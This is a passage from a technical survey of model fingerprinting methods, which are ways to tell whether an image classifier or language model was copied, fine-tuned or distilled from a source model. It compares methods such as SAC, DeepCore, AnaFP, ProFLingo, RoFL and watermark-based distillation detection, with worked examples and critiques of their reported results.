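If 17 of the 18 distilled models and 3 of the 18 reference models output t, the score is 17/18 × 15/18, or about 0.79. Without the reference models, the search would favor images that fool every classifier, which is what a dishonest accuser would want. The method combines all 36 models into one large network whose output approximates the score, adjusts the pixels to raise it, and keeps only images that score at least 0.95. With 18 models of each kind, an image passes only if every distilled model outputs t and no reference model does, because a single exception lowers the score to 17/18, or about 0.944.

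The perfect scores did not carry over to new models. Lukas and colleagues limited how far any pixel could change, and with their tightest limit the average score on five unseen distilled and reference models was 0.49. The distilled models gave the expected answer 85% of the time and the reference models 42%. With the loosest limit these figures rose to 98% and 75%, so larger pixel changes made both kinds of model more likely to give the expected answer.

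Even so, the method achieved an AUC of 1.0 on ten unseen distilled and reference models, at an intermediate limit where the match rates of the two kinds differed by about 30 percentage points. The reference models still matched on more than half of the queries, compared with the 10% expected from random guessing. Lukas and colleagues attribute this partly to natural confusions. An independent model fooled by an altered image of a cat will probably call it a dog, which is often the expected answer. They also found that models trained on the same data tended to share weaknesses. At this limit, they counted a model as a copy only if it matched on at least 75% of the queries, so a match rate of 60% would not be enough, even though it is far above chance.

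In a second experiment, on reduced-size images from 100 ImageNet classes, they built the fingerprint with 14 distilled and 15 reference models. They then tested distilled and independent models of five architectures each. The distilled models matched on 76% to 99% of the queries and the independent models on 34% to 61%, so the most similar independent model was only 15 percentage points below the least similar distilled one.

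Fine-tuning and moderate pruning did not remove the fingerprint, but adversarial training did. This method adds adversarial examples to the training data so that the model learns to classify them correctly. CIFAR-10 models distilled with adversarial training matched on only 15% of the queries, well below the rate for independently trained models. The fingerprint also failed when the copier started from a network already trained on other ImageNet pictures and had access to CIFAR-10 images.

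### Comparing patterns instead of labels

Someone who copies a model can also change its list of labels. If they retrain a stolen animal classifier to recognize vehicles, the expected answer "dog" no longer exists and every query fails. *Are You Stealing My Model?* (Guan, Liang and He, 2022) addresses both this problem and adversarial training with a method called sample correlation (SAC). SAC measures which images a model treats as similar to each other, regardless of the labels it gives them.

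For each image, the tester records the suspect model's output, which is a probability for each label. The tester then computes the cosine similarity between every pair of outputs and puts the results in a table called the correlation matrix. The distance between two models is the average absolute difference between corresponding entries of their matrices.

Here is an invented example with three images. The derived model started from the source model's weights but was retrained for new labels. The independent model has the same labels as the source.

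| Model and its labels | Output for A | Output for B | Output for C | A and B | A and C | B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source (cat, dog, truck) | 0.8, 0.2, 0 | 0.7, 0.3, 0 | 0, 0.1, 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Derived (bus, horse, fox) | 0, 0.2, 0.8 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 | 0.9, 0.1, 0 | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Independent (cat, dog, truck) | 0.9, 0.1, 0 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 | 0, 0.2, 0.8 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.99 |

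The last three columns show the similarities. For the source model's outputs on A and B, multiplying matching entries and adding the results gives 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. Dividing this by the lengths of the two lists, about 0.825 and 0.762, gives 0.99. The source model's full matrix has the rows (1, 0.99, 0.03), (0.99, 1, 0.04) and (0.03, 0.04, 1). Each pair appears twice, and the diagonal is 1 because every output is identical to itself.

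The derived model's similarities differ from the source's by 0, 0 and 0.13. Counting each pair twice and dividing by the nine entries gives a distance of 2 × 0.13 / 9, or about 0.03. For the independent model, the differences are 0.82, 0 and 0.95, which gives a distance of about 0.39. Comparing labels would have made the independent model look closer to the source, because both label A a cat and C a truck, while the derived model can't output either label.

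Ordinary photographs work less well in this method because good classifiers group them in the same way. Guan and colleagues tried two kinds of harder image. SAC-w uses training images that the source model and several models distilled from it all misclassify. SAC-m pastes a patch of one photograph into another, a technique called CutMix, and sometimes flips the result. SAC-m needs no extra models, and preparing its CIFAR-10 fingerprint took 4.45 seconds, compared with about seven hours for conferrable examples.

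The experiments used CIFAR-10 and 100 classes of Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Guan and colleagues trained 20 independent models, five of each of four architectures, and five models of each architecture for every kind of copying tested across architectures. Both versions of SAC had an AUC of 1.00 for fine-tuned, pruned and ordinary distilled models on both datasets, and for models retrained on new labels. When the copier added adversarial training to distillation, the AUC on CIFAR-10 was 1.00 for SAC-w and 0.92 for SAC-m, compared with 0.54 for IPGuard and 0.52 for conferrable examples, which are both close to guessing.

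Conferrable examples also did worse here on ordinary distilled CIFAR-10 models than in the original paper, so a perfect score on ten models of one kind evidently did not guarantee success on others. The AUC was 0.83 when the copier saw only the source model's labels. Guan and colleagues gave the copier a separate half of the training images and tested several architectures.

SAC works best when the suspect model returns its probabilities. If it returns only a label, the tester can substitute a made-up output that puts most of the probability on that label. This worked for most kinds of copying. But for CIFAR-10 models fully retrained on new labels, the AUC fell to 0.0, meaning that every independent model looked more like the source than any of the derived models did.

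### Unaltered photographs

All of these methods except SAC-w alter their images. *Model Fingerprinting with Benign Inputs* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2023) showed that unaltered photographs can be enough if the tester chooses them well. If an image is too easy, all models classify it correctly, so independent models look like copies. A model's answer on an image that is too hard is close to random and may change after a small modification to the model, so the test misses real copies. The best images are ones that independent models disagree on but a model and its variants still tend to classify the same way.

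For each photograph, Maho and colleagues recorded only whether a model's answer was right or wrong. They calculated how much knowing one model's pattern of mistakes helps predict another's, a quantity called mutual information, and converted it into a distance. The distance is 0 if each pattern fully determines the other and 1 if they are statistically unrelated.

The experiment covered 35 public ImageNet models and 1,046 variants of them. Some variants had altered weights, while others processed the image before classifying it, for example by compressing it. Testing every model and variant against all 35 originals gave 1,081 matching pairs and 36,754 non-matching pairs. Maho and colleagues set the threshold so that 5% of the non-matching pairs would count as matches, then measured how many matching pairs the test detected with 100 queries.

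| Choice of images | True matches detected |
|---|---|
| Random photographs | 79.4% |
| 30% that the source model classifies correctly, 70% that it gets wrong | 91.1% |
| Photographs on which a group of models disagree most | 95.2% |
| IPGuard's altered images | 66.9% |

Choosing the images well mattered more than altering them. The 30/70 mixture is practical because the owner needs only the source model and some labeled photographs. IPGuard did especially badly on models with all layers fine-tuned, detecting 0.5% of them, although Cao and colleagues had found perfect match rates after the same kind of modification. The results possibly differ because Maho and colleagues generated IPGuard's images with a faster technique, which may have left the images closer to the decision boundary. A false positive rate of 5% is also lenient.

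### Very confident answers

The early work also assumed that fingerprint images should lie near the boundary. *DeepCore* (Sun, Zhang and Li, 2024) instead uses "core points", which lie far inside the region for their label. To make them, it starts with a randomly chosen image for each label and adjusts the pixels until the source model is as confident of that label as possible. Comparing labels at these points would reveal very little, so the method compares scores.

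These scores reach extreme values that training did not require. After 300 rounds of adjustment, the source model gave one CIFAR-10 core point a score of 67.4. Derived and distilled models scored it about 41 points lower on average, and independent models about 59 points lower. The copies came closer to the source model's score than the independent models did, but they did not reproduce it. The adjusted copy in the earlier curve-fitting example behaved the same way far from the data.

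Sun and colleagues tested 80 copies, half of them distilled, and 21 independent models. They made the independent models hard to tell from copies by giving them architectures similar to the source's or training data that overlapped with the source's by up to 100%. Comparing the core points by cosine similarity, as SAC does, they made no errors on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, they missed 3% of the copies and wrongly flagged 4% of the independent models, or about one of the 21. On the same CIFAR-100 models, SAC-w wrongly flagged 43% and SAC-m 52%. SAC's perfect AUCs had come from tests where the independent models were apparently easier to tell from the source.

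*DeepCore* shows that a fingerprint doesn't have to lie near the decision boundary. Its adjustments leave visible distortions in the images, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the operator of a suspect model might notice them, so the paper doesn't show that normal-looking images are enough. The tester also needs the model's scores.

### Learning the images and the test together

By 2024 an owner had to choose both a kind of image and a way to compare the answers. MetaV learned to make both choices from examples, but it needed many derived and independent models, which take a lot of computation to train. *LiteGuard* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) needs only one source model and one independent model. For more variety, it adds checkpoints, which are copies of a network saved at intervals during training.

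Each fingerprint image in *LiteGuard* has its own small verifier. The verifier multiplies each number in the suspect model's output by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the pixels and the weights together so that this value approaches 1 for the source model and its checkpoints, and 0 for the independent model and its checkpoints. To test a suspect, the owner averages the values from 100 image-verifier pairs. MetaV trains all its images with one large verifier, which can easily overfit to the few models it is trained on. *LiteGuard* reduces that risk by training each pair separately.

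The researchers tested the method on the source model, 90 versions derived or distilled from it, and 100 independent models. Of these, they had used only the source to build the fingerprint. The AUC on CIFAR-100 was 0.936, compared with 0.676 for MetaV and 0.708 for IPGuard. It was 0.996 for fine-tuned models but only 0.786 for distilled ones. Because the verifier accepts any list of numbers, the method also works for models that aren't classifiers. For a model that predicts protein properties, the overall AUC was 0.902, but for distilled versions it was 0.534, hardly better than guessing.

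### How far from the boundary?

IPGuard's inventors chose k by trial and error to balance robustness and uniqueness. A fingerprint far from the boundary is robust, meaning that it survives changes to the model, but one close to the boundary is more likely to be unique to the source model and its descendants. A second paper by Yang, Geng and colleagues, *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection* (2026), expresses this trade-off as two inequalities.

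Their method, AnaFP, starts with an image that the source model classifies very confidently and finds the smallest change that alters the label. Let d be the size of that change. The method then extends the change in the same direction by a factor τ, so τ = 1 lands on the boundary and a larger τ goes past it. The permitted range is

1 + 2ε / (g · d) < τ < m / (2 · L · d).

The left side is the condition for robustness. The image lies a distance (τ − 1)d past the boundary, and g is how quickly the new label's lead over the old one grows there, so the lead is about g(τ − 1)d. If modifying the source model can change any score by at most ε, then in the worst case the new label loses ε and the old label gains ε, so the lead has to be greater than 2ε.

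The right side is the condition for uniqueness. Independent models should also classify the starting image correctly, and m is the smallest lead in score that the correct label has over any other label in any of these models. L is the most that their scores can change per unit of distance. Moving the image a distance τd can therefore lower the correct label's score by up to Lτd and raise another label's by as much, which shrinks the lead by up to 2Lτd. If 2Lτd is less than m, every independent model still outputs the original label, so none matches the fingerprint.

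Suppose d = 1, g = 4, ε = 1, m = 8 and L = 2. The factor must be between 1.5 and 2. If heavier modification raises ε to 3, the lower limit becomes 2.5, so no value works. The owner would have to accept either missed copies or a risk of matches with independent models. An image beyond the upper limit might still separate the models, but the inequality no longer rules out a match.

Both conditions can seldom be met with real models. The true values of ε, m and L depend on every possible derived and independent model, so Yang and colleagues estimated them from six models of each kind. When they used values close to the worst cases for m and L, no image satisfied both conditions. They then gradually relaxed the requirements. Using the median for m and L gave 56 usable images and an AUC of 0.957 on CIFAR-10. Relaxing the requirements much further gave 1,158 images, but the AUC fell to 0.896.

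The median describes a typical model, so the working version of AnaFP doesn't rule out a match with an independent model. The lower limit is also approximate, because it assumes the lead keeps growing at the rate measured on the boundary. The inequalities are therefore most useful for discarding poor images and choosing a separate distance for each of the others. Separate distances worked better than one fixed lead for all images, which is roughly what IPGuard's k provides.

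The main tests used 120 derived or distilled models and 120 independent ones for each task. AnaFP's AUC was 0.957 on CIFAR-10 and 0.893 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.715 and 0.725 for IPGuard. On CIFAR-10, AnaFP's AUC was at least 0.978 for pruned, fine-tuned and adversarially trained models, but 0.756 for distilled models. At the threshold that Yang and colleagues report, it detected 80% of these distilled models and wrongly flagged 22% of independent ones. On CIFAR-100, its AUC for distilled models was only 0.596.

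*LiteGuard* reports a much higher figure, 0.786, for distilled CIFAR-100 models, but the two papers evidently used test models of different difficulty. Both tested ADV-TRA, a 2024 method that follows a path of images across several boundaries. Its AUC on distilled CIFAR-100 models was 0.816 in the *LiteGuard* paper and 0.561 in the AnaFP paper.

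## How are rare prompts found, and do a model's descendants still answer them?

The owner of an image classifier can move a picture toward a decision boundary by changing its pixels a little at a time. A token can only be replaced with another token, so methods for language models search over whole tokens. They also usually try each prompt in several templates, because a chat service puts the user's text inside a template, often with standing instructions called a system prompt, and a prompt that works in one template may fail in another.

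### Forcing a wrong answer

In *ProFLingo*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) adapted adversarial examples to these conditions. They wrote 50 easy questions and chose a wrong answer for each, such as "north" for "Where does the sun rise?". For each question, they searched for a 32-token prefix that makes the source model give the chosen answer. If many of the same prefixes also make a suspect model give the chosen answers, it probably descends from the source.

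The prefix starts as random tokens. For each of its 32 positions, the search uses a gradient to estimate how much every possible replacement token would raise the probability of the wrong answer. It then tries 16 replacements per position, drawn at random from the 128 with the best estimates. The search measures the actual effect of each round's 512 trial prompts and keeps the best changes. Producing one query takes 256 rounds, or about an hour and a half on a single graphics processor.

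Prompts found by an unrestricted search can carry meaning, which makes them poor fingerprints. A prefix containing "northern sunrise" might mislead any model. Jin and colleagues therefore allowed only tokens that are fragments of words, banned the keyword of the wrong answer, and ran the search on two templates at once. They compared the result with plain searches using GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), which other researchers had devised to make chatbots ignore their safety training, and ARCA, a similar method. They tested eight public models derived from Llama 2 7B and eight unrelated models.

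| Search method | Match rates of derived models | Match rates of unrelated models |
|---|---|---|
| ProFLingo | 18–58% | 0–4% |
| GCG | 20–68% | 4–16% |
| ARCA | 16–52% | 0–10% |

The restrictions removed few of the matches on derived models and most of the matches on unrelated ones. With Mistral 7B as the source, eight derived models matched on 14% to 32% of the queries, while unrelated models matched on at most 4%. A later release, Mistral 7B v0.2, matched on 70%. Jin and colleagues regard it as a separate model trained in a similar way, but inherited weights would explain the figure just as well.

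To see how quickly the fingerprint wears off, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B themselves at a high learning rate, so each training step changed the weights a lot. The match rate fell from 96% to 62% after only 800 examples. The decline slowed after about 40,000 examples, and the match rate never fell below 24% over 240,000 examples. The choice of answers may partly explain the decline. Instruction data consists largely of sensible questions with correct answers, so almost any such dataset trains the model away from claiming that the sun rises in the north.

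Code Llama matched on only 6% of the prompts. Jin and colleagues exclude it from the derived models because it had so much extra training. But it started from Llama 2's weights, so an owner relying on this test would have missed a real descendant.

### Letting the model choose the answer

In *RoFL*, Tsai, Guo and colleagues (2025) start from an improbable prompt and accept whatever reply the source model gives, instead of requiring a wrong answer. The paper's current version calls this method RAFP.

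The method draws the opening tokens uniformly at random from the vocabulary, so every run starts differently. It picks the rest by bottom-k sampling, which draws each token from the k tokens with the lowest next-token probability under the source model. With k at 2,000 and a length of 32 tokens, the result is almost certainly a string nobody has written before. A natural rarity score for a prompt is the average negative log-probability of its tokens, which is the logarithm of its perplexity. If a model gave equal probability to all 32,000 tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary, any prompt would score about 10.4. A prompt whose tokens each have a probability of one in a million scores 13.8.

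The source model then replies to this prompt by greedy decoding, and the reply, nine tokens long in the paper's implementation, becomes the expected response y. The fingerprint now works on the source model, but perhaps only by a small margin. If each of the nine tokens had a probability of 0.6, the whole response would have a probability of about 0.01, and a modest change to the weights could make a different token the most likely one. Raising each token's probability to 0.95 would give the response a probability of 0.63 and make each token far more likely than any alternative.

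The last stage looks for a prompt that does this. It keeps y fixed and replaces tokens in x, using GCG, to maximize

Σ over models M′ Σ over system prompts h of log p_M′( y | h, x ).

The models M′ are the source and some versions the owner has fine-tuned. The owner can't know what a copier will do to the model, but a response that survives two different fine-tunings and several system prompts has a better chance of surviving a third fine-tuning. The sum rewards only reliability, so the prompt's strangeness comes from its starting point. The finished prompts still had far higher perplexity than ordinary ones.

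GCG normally stops once a prompt succeeds. Tsai and colleagues found that prompts taken from the first success could fail on fine-tuned models, so their search continues until it has succeeded 20 times. The distance k in IPGuard has much the same purpose, because a small change to the model can easily change the label of a point just past the boundary. One of the prompts mixes Latin, Cyrillic and Chinese script around the English word "historical", and the model gives the same reply to it with and without a system prompt.

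### Why a rare response should survive

Tsai and colleagues expect these responses to last because nobody's fine-tuning data contains anything like them. They support this with a lemma that training on ordinary data barely changes the log-probability of a rare response.

Let F be log p(y | x), the log-probability of the fingerprint response. Suppose a copier trains the model for one step on n examples. The gradient of an example is the direction to move the weights to make that example more likely, and the learning rate η sets how far they move.

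1. The step moves the weights by η times the average of the n gradients.
2. To a first approximation, F then changes by η times the average overlap between F's own gradient and those of the examples. The overlap is the inner product, which is positive if an example pushes the response up and negative if it pushes it down.
3. If no gradient is longer than G, no overlap can be larger than G² in either direction.
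4. Suppose that a share ε of the examples is rare text, which might pull on the response with full force, and that the pulls of the common examples cancel on average. The expected overlap is then at most εG².
5. The n examples are only a sample, so their average differs somewhat from the expected one. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of independent bounded numbers can stray, keeps the difference below G²√(2 ln(2/δ)/n), except with probability δ.

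Adding the last two quantities gives

|change in F| ≤ η · G² · ( ε + √( 2 ln(2/δ) / n ) ).

If one example in 1,000 is rare (ε = 0.001), n is 10,000, and the required confidence is 95% (δ = 0.05), then the square root is about 0.027 and the bound is about 0.028 · η · G². If η · G² is 1, for illustration, the probability of the response changes by less than 3% of its value.

Whether so small a change matters depends on how large a lead the search has given the top token. Suppose the model is choosing between two tokens with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49. Their logarithms differ by only 0.04, so lowering the larger by 0.028 and raising the smaller by the same amount would reverse their order. At 0.95 and 0.05 the difference is 2.9, and the same change is far too small to reverse the order. In the glitch-token experiment, code-davinci-002 had a near tie between "dis" and "dist", and its two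 descendants gave different answers.

The proof is much narrower than the claim. It covers a single step, but fine-tuning takes hundreds or thousands. If 1,000 steps each moved the full amount the bound allows in the same direction, the total would be 28 · η · G², which guarantees nothing. Each step also uses a small batch instead of the whole dataset. For a batch of 64 examples, the square-root term alone is 0.34.

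Without the assumption in step 4, the average overlap is limited only by G², and the bound is about 35 times larger. Random differences between examples may well cancel, but fine-tuning also teaches habits that apply to every prompt. A chatbot that learns to reply in polite English, or to ask what the user meant when a message makes no sense, also learns not to reply with nine tokens of gibberish. The effects of examples that teach such habits add up. A prompt's rarity therefore protects its response far better from training on particular facts than from training on general habits.

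The lemma also has no bearing on whether a reply is unique to a model and its descendants, because it only compares a model with an earlier state of itself. If every language model replied to strange prompts by repeating the last few tokens, that reply could survive fine-tuning perfectly and still not distinguish a copied model from an independently trained one.

### Retention after fine-tuning

The experiments cover the many steps that the proof leaves out. Tsai and colleagues made ten fingerprints for each of four base models and then fine-tuned each model separately on five public datasets of instructions, conversations and code. What they call the "true positive rate" is a match rate, calculated over fingerprints. These are its averages for the five fine-tuned versions:

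| Models used in the search | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model alone | 93.5% | 84% | 76% | 100% |
| Source and one fine-tuned version | 96% | 92% | 88% | 92% |
| Source and two fine-tuned versions | 100% | 92% | 100% | 100% |

For Llama 2 13B in the bottom row, the paper's own summary gives 93.3% because it includes the unmodified model in the average. With LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources by training a small set of added weights, the full method kept every fingerprint on all four models.

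The bottom two rows probably overstate how well the method works. Tsai and colleagues took the extra models for the search from the same five fine-tuning tasks as the test models, so one or two of the five test models had apparently been used to choose the prompts. The top row doesn't have this problem, and its figures are still high. They also avoided the problem in a second experiment, where they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on three datasets in succession and used other datasets for the search. Prompts from the full method still matched 100% of the time after the third round, while the match rate for prompts from a search on the source model alone fell to 88%, then 75%, then 62.5%.

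Plain GCG prompts with a response fixed in advance did far worse, matching on 23% to 63% after fine-tuning. But they had matched on only 25% to 80% before fine-tuning, so most of the failures came from the search. Making a model produce an arbitrary string is hard, so RoFL uses a string that the model already produces.

Models that other people had fine-tuned for their own purposes were a harder test. Tsai and colleagues tested nine public derivatives of Llama 2 7B, each with the system prompt its makers recommend. They also tried ten ProFLingo-style queries on these models, six of which appear in the original ProFLingo experiment, which used 50 queries.

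| Derived model | ProFLingo, tested by Jin and colleagues | ProFLingo, tested by Tsai and colleagues | RoFL, source model alone | RoFL, with two fine-tuned versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 chat (official) | 18% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Chinese chat | 36% | 40% | 0% | 80% |
| Japanese (ELYZA) | 42% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Spanish instructions | 42% | 30% | 0% | 60% |
| Meditron (medicine) | 46% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
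| Orca 2 (reasoning) | 36% | 30% | 0% | 40% |
| Llama 2 DPO v0.1 | – | 30% | 20% | 40% |
| Llama 2 DPO Full | – | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Tulu 2 DPO | – | 40% | 20% | 40% |

The full method averages 60% here, compared with 100% on the five versions of the same model fine-tuned in the laboratory. For prompts found using the source model alone, the average drops from 93.5% to 18%, and five of the nine models gave none of the expected responses. The method evidently needs the search on several versions to be usable on models outside the laboratory. Rarity alone also doesn't explain why the responses persist, contrary to the argument from missing training data, since the prompts in the third results column were rare too.

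ProFLingo does better on Meditron, scoring 46% and 60% in the two tests, compared with 20% for RoFL. All of RoFL's figures in this test are multiples of 20%, so its Meditron score may come from one matching prompt out of five. Tsai and colleagues count even one match as a successful identification, because none of the five unrelated models they tried gave any of the responses.

The last three models in the table went through DPO (direct preference optimization), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. *AttnDiff* (2026), a paper on a rival method that needs access to the weights, also reports ProFLingo results for such models. It gives a match rate of only 4% for Tulu 2 DPO, where Tsai and colleagues found 40%. Part of the gap may come from Tsai and colleagues' procedure. If a model samples its replies, they try each query five times and count one success as a match.

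The amount of fine-tuning doesn't predict the loss of matches very well. In the same ProFLingo tests, a finance model trained on 5 million tokens matched on 24% of queries, while Vicuna, trained on 370 million, matched on 52%. Much heavier training does eventually lower the match rate. A Chinese model trained on 13 billion tokens matched on 28%, and Llemma, a mathematics model trained on 700 billion by the paper's count, matched on 14%. Two models tuned with PPO, an older way of training on human preferences, still matched on every query.

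Zhang and colleagues argue that both ProFLingo and RoFL depend on particular responses, which can shift even when a model's underlying preferences have hardly changed. These results fit that argument, since a descendant that has learned to begin each answer with a polite phrase fails a test that requires nine exact tokens, regardless of what else it has inherited.

Planted fingerprints don't necessarily last longer than found ones. *CTCC* (2025), which presents a method of planting a fingerprint across several turns of a conversation, compared it with two earlier planted fingerprints and with ProFLingo. After Llama 2 was fine-tuned with LoRA on any of three instruction datasets, both earlier planted fingerprints disappeared completely. ProFLingo still matched on 74% to 100% of its queries, and the new method on 41% to 97%.

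### Quantization and pruning

Someone who copies a model may also compress it to make it cheaper to run. One way to do this is quantization, which rounds every weight to one of a fixed set of values, 256 at 8 bits and 16 at 4 bits. The lemma doesn't apply, because quantization isn't training. RoFL's match rate stayed high at 16 and 8 bits but dropped significantly at 4 bits.

Tsai and colleagues reply that at 4 bits the model's score on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, also fell sharply, which would make the copy much less valuable. But the loss depends on the quantization method. *AttnDiff* describes GPTQ, a widely used alternative, as compressing weights to 4 or 8 bits with minimal degradation, and 4-bit copies of popular models are common, so an owner can't assume that quantizing to 4 bits ruins a copied model.

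ProFLingo's match rates fell less in the tests reported in *CTCC*. They were unchanged when the models were quantized to 8 bits, at 100% for Llama 2 and 92% for Mistral, and fell to 90% and 73% at 4 bits. The three planted fingerprints stayed between 90% and 100% at 4 bits on both models. An owner who plants a fingerprint can train the model until it gives the chosen reply with near certainty, whereas a search over prompts leaves the weights unchanged.

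Pruning does more damage, and the kind of pruning matters more than the amount. *AttnDiff* reports that ProFLingo still matched on 88% of queries after random pruning removed 5% of Llama 2 7B, but on only 6% after pruning removed the 5% with the smallest weights. At 10%, the match rate was 48% with random pruning and 26% with pruning by each part's estimated importance. *CTCC* reports 32% and 2% for the corresponding tests, so results can differ widely even when the pruning is similar.

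In the *AttnDiff* tests, ProFLingo had an AUC of 0.84 across 36 related and 33 unrelated models, many of them heavily modified. Its AUC was 1.0 in the original experiment, where all the derived models were ordinary fine-tunes and Code Llama was not counted.

### Distilled models

All of these results concern models that started from the source's weights. Tsai and colleagues say that RoFL does not withstand distillation, which they add probably takes as much computation as training the original model. But even in 2025, a copier could avoid much of that computation by fine-tuning an existing open model on the source's replies. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, put this at a fraction of the original training cost.

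The lemma explains why a model keeps a response it already gives, so it doesn't apply to a distilled model, which starts from different weights and never gave the response to begin with. The distilled model would have to learn the response from the source model's replies, and few people copying a model would think to send it gibberish.

Some published results on "distilled" models don't show whether a fingerprint passes from teacher to student. *AttnDiff* reports that ProFLingo matched on 44% to 56% of queries for four such models, including DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. DeepSeek made that model by training Qwen2.5-14B on replies from its own R1 model. The test used Qwen's fingerprint, and the model inherited Qwen's weights, so for this test it counts as a derivative of Qwen. Testing distillation would have required a fingerprint of R1.

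To detect distillation, researchers have mostly used marks in ordinary replies, which a distilled model (the "student") can hardly avoid learning from. The basic technique uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into "green" tokens and the rest, with a new split at every position. The source model (the "teacher") chooses green tokens slightly more often than it otherwise would. A student trained on enough of this text also chooses them slightly more often, and anyone with the key can test for this.

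Let γ be the share of tokens that are green and g the share observed in n tokens sampled from the suspect, each in a different context. If the suspect has nothing to do with the key, g should be close to γ, and the probability of an excess this large is at most

p = exp( −2n (g − γ)² ).

With γ at 0.5 and 10,000 tokens, a green share of 51.5% gives p = 0.011, while a share of 50.5% gives p = 0.61, which is no evidence. The tester doesn't have to guess how independent models behave, as they would with the match rate of a found fingerprint, because the randomness comes from the key.

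A stronger preference is easier to detect but makes the teacher's replies worse. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* reduces this harm by concentrating on tokens that a student is likely to learn. A small stand-in model estimates the probability q of each possible next token, and L is the total probability of the green ones. The method raises the score of a green token in proportion to q(1 − L) and lowers that of any other token in proportion to qL. If L is 0.4, a green token with a probability of 0.3 gets a boost of 0.18 before scaling, while one with a probability of 0.001 gets 0.0006. On school mathematics problems, with the teacher equally accurate under both methods, the p-value fell from 0.09 to 0.01.

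A distilled model acquires only what its training covers, so a mark meant to carry over to it has to be in likely words. The reasoning behind rare prompts is nearly the opposite, because an inherited response survives best where later training doesn't reach.

Counting green tokens works poorly when the copier collected replies at low temperature. It also works poorly when the key's division depends on several preceding tokens, because the same sequences seldom recur. Chang and colleagues use a signal that doesn't need exact repetition, which accounts for the higher detection rates they report. They feed the suspect's text to a small model of their own and calculate the gradient, the direction in which that model's weights would move if it trained on the text. They do the same with text the teacher generates under the real key and under many decoy keys. They then remove the 100 directions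 in which models without the watermark vary most, since these reflect the subject matter, and compare what remains by cosine similarity.

If the suspect never learned from watermarked text, the real key is no more likely than any decoy to rank first. With 999 decoys, that would happen by chance one time in 1,000. The signal survived quantization, pruning and further reinforcement learning. Continued training on clean text weakened it in the suspect's output, but anyone with the weights could still find it easily.

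A positive result shows that the suspect learned from text written under the key, but not how that text entered its training data. A developer who trained on web pages might have picked up the teacher's replies from users who had posted them, without ever querying the teacher.

The choice of comparison models also matters here. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) tests a watermark for mixture-of-experts models, which pass each token through only a few of their many subnetworks. The researchers had a watermarked model continue 40,000 snippets of web text, then trained Llama 3 8B on the results. The watermark carried over to Llama, even though it has no such subnetworks. But control models trained on text from an unmarked version of the same mixture-of-experts model also triggered the test, slightly more often than the 1% false-positive rate it was designed to allow. The paper recommends including such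 controls when setting the threshold, since ordinary independent models don't show how training on the unmarked model's text affects the score.

All of these marks must be in place before the copying. According to Chang and colleagues, Anthropic adds watermarks to text from Claude models released since August 2026. The exchanges Anthropic complained about in February came from earlier models, so a student trained on those replies would not have learned this watermark.

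## How are responses compared, and when is agreement a match?

A tester who has collected responses from both models needs one rule for deciding when two responses agree and another for deciding how much agreement makes a match. The list below gives the main ways to compare responses, from strictest to loosest.

| Comparison | What counts as agreement | What the tester needs from the suspect | Main risk |
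|---|---|---|---|
| Exact text | The reply is identical to the expected one | Text | Missing a copy |
| Keyword | The reply contains the expected word | Text | Flagging an independent model |
| Two named tokens | The suspect prefers the same one of two tokens | Token probabilities, or text from many repeated queries | Chance agreement, unless there are many prompts |
| Token probabilities | Both models find the same tokens likely | Token probabilities, or text that the source model can score | Flagging a model with similar habits |
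| Distributions of answers | Many sampled answers vary in similar ways | Text from many repeated queries | Either error, depending on the threshold |

### From identical text to similar distributions

An independent model is unlikely to reproduce a long reply exactly, but even an unmodified copy can fail to, because a longer reply has more places to diverge. Even one-word answers can vary. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, gave 165 models ten simple tasks in four languages, such as naming a random number. At temperature zero, the models gave the same one-word answer every time in 90.4% of cases when a single provider ran the model, and in 84.5% when several did.

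Short expected replies don't reliably prevent false positives either. TRAP, an earlier method, searches for a prompt that makes the source model produce a chosen string. In *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested TRAP with Llama 3 8B as the source and an answer length of three. TRAP flagged 59.6% of the fine-tuned derivatives and 50% of the unrelated models. They attribute these results to the fragility of fixed strings, which would explain the missed derivatives but not the false positives.

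Keyword matching tolerates changes in wording, such as an added polite phrase. But a program that only searches for "north" would also accept "The sun does not rise in the north."

Differences in wording don't matter if the tester only checks which of two named tokens the suspect is more likely to produce. But any model will favor one of the two, so a single agreement is very weak evidence that the suspect is a copy.

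Token probabilities also show near ties that a single reply does not, such as the one between "dis" and "dist" in the glitch-token experiment. If the suspect returns only text, the tester can use the source model to calculate how probable that text is. This can mislead, because a good language model assigns fairly high probability to most fluent text, whoever wrote it.

The loosest approach compares whole collections of answers, much as SAC's correlation matrix compares patterns across images. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, sample several replies to each prompt from two models and calculate

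distance = (average similarity within the first model's replies) + (average similarity within the second's) − 2 × (average similarity between the two sets).

One method measures the similarity of two replies by the share of positions where they have the same token. If replies from the same model agree at 30% of positions and replies from different models at 20%, the distance between the models is 0.3 + 0.3 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.2. For two identical models, the distance should be close to zero. To check whether a distance could be due to luck, the tester can shuffle the replies between the two sets many times and recalculate the distance each time. This method needs only the text of the replies. *DiFR* (2025) contrasts it with a test that ranks one reply from the suspect model among about 100 from a reference model, which requires the reference model's probabilities.

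Gao and colleagues designed their test to check whether a provider is running the model it advertises, so the test treats any modified version as a different model. When they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, the test detected the change more than half the time after only 42 training steps. A result of "different" therefore doesn't rule out copying.

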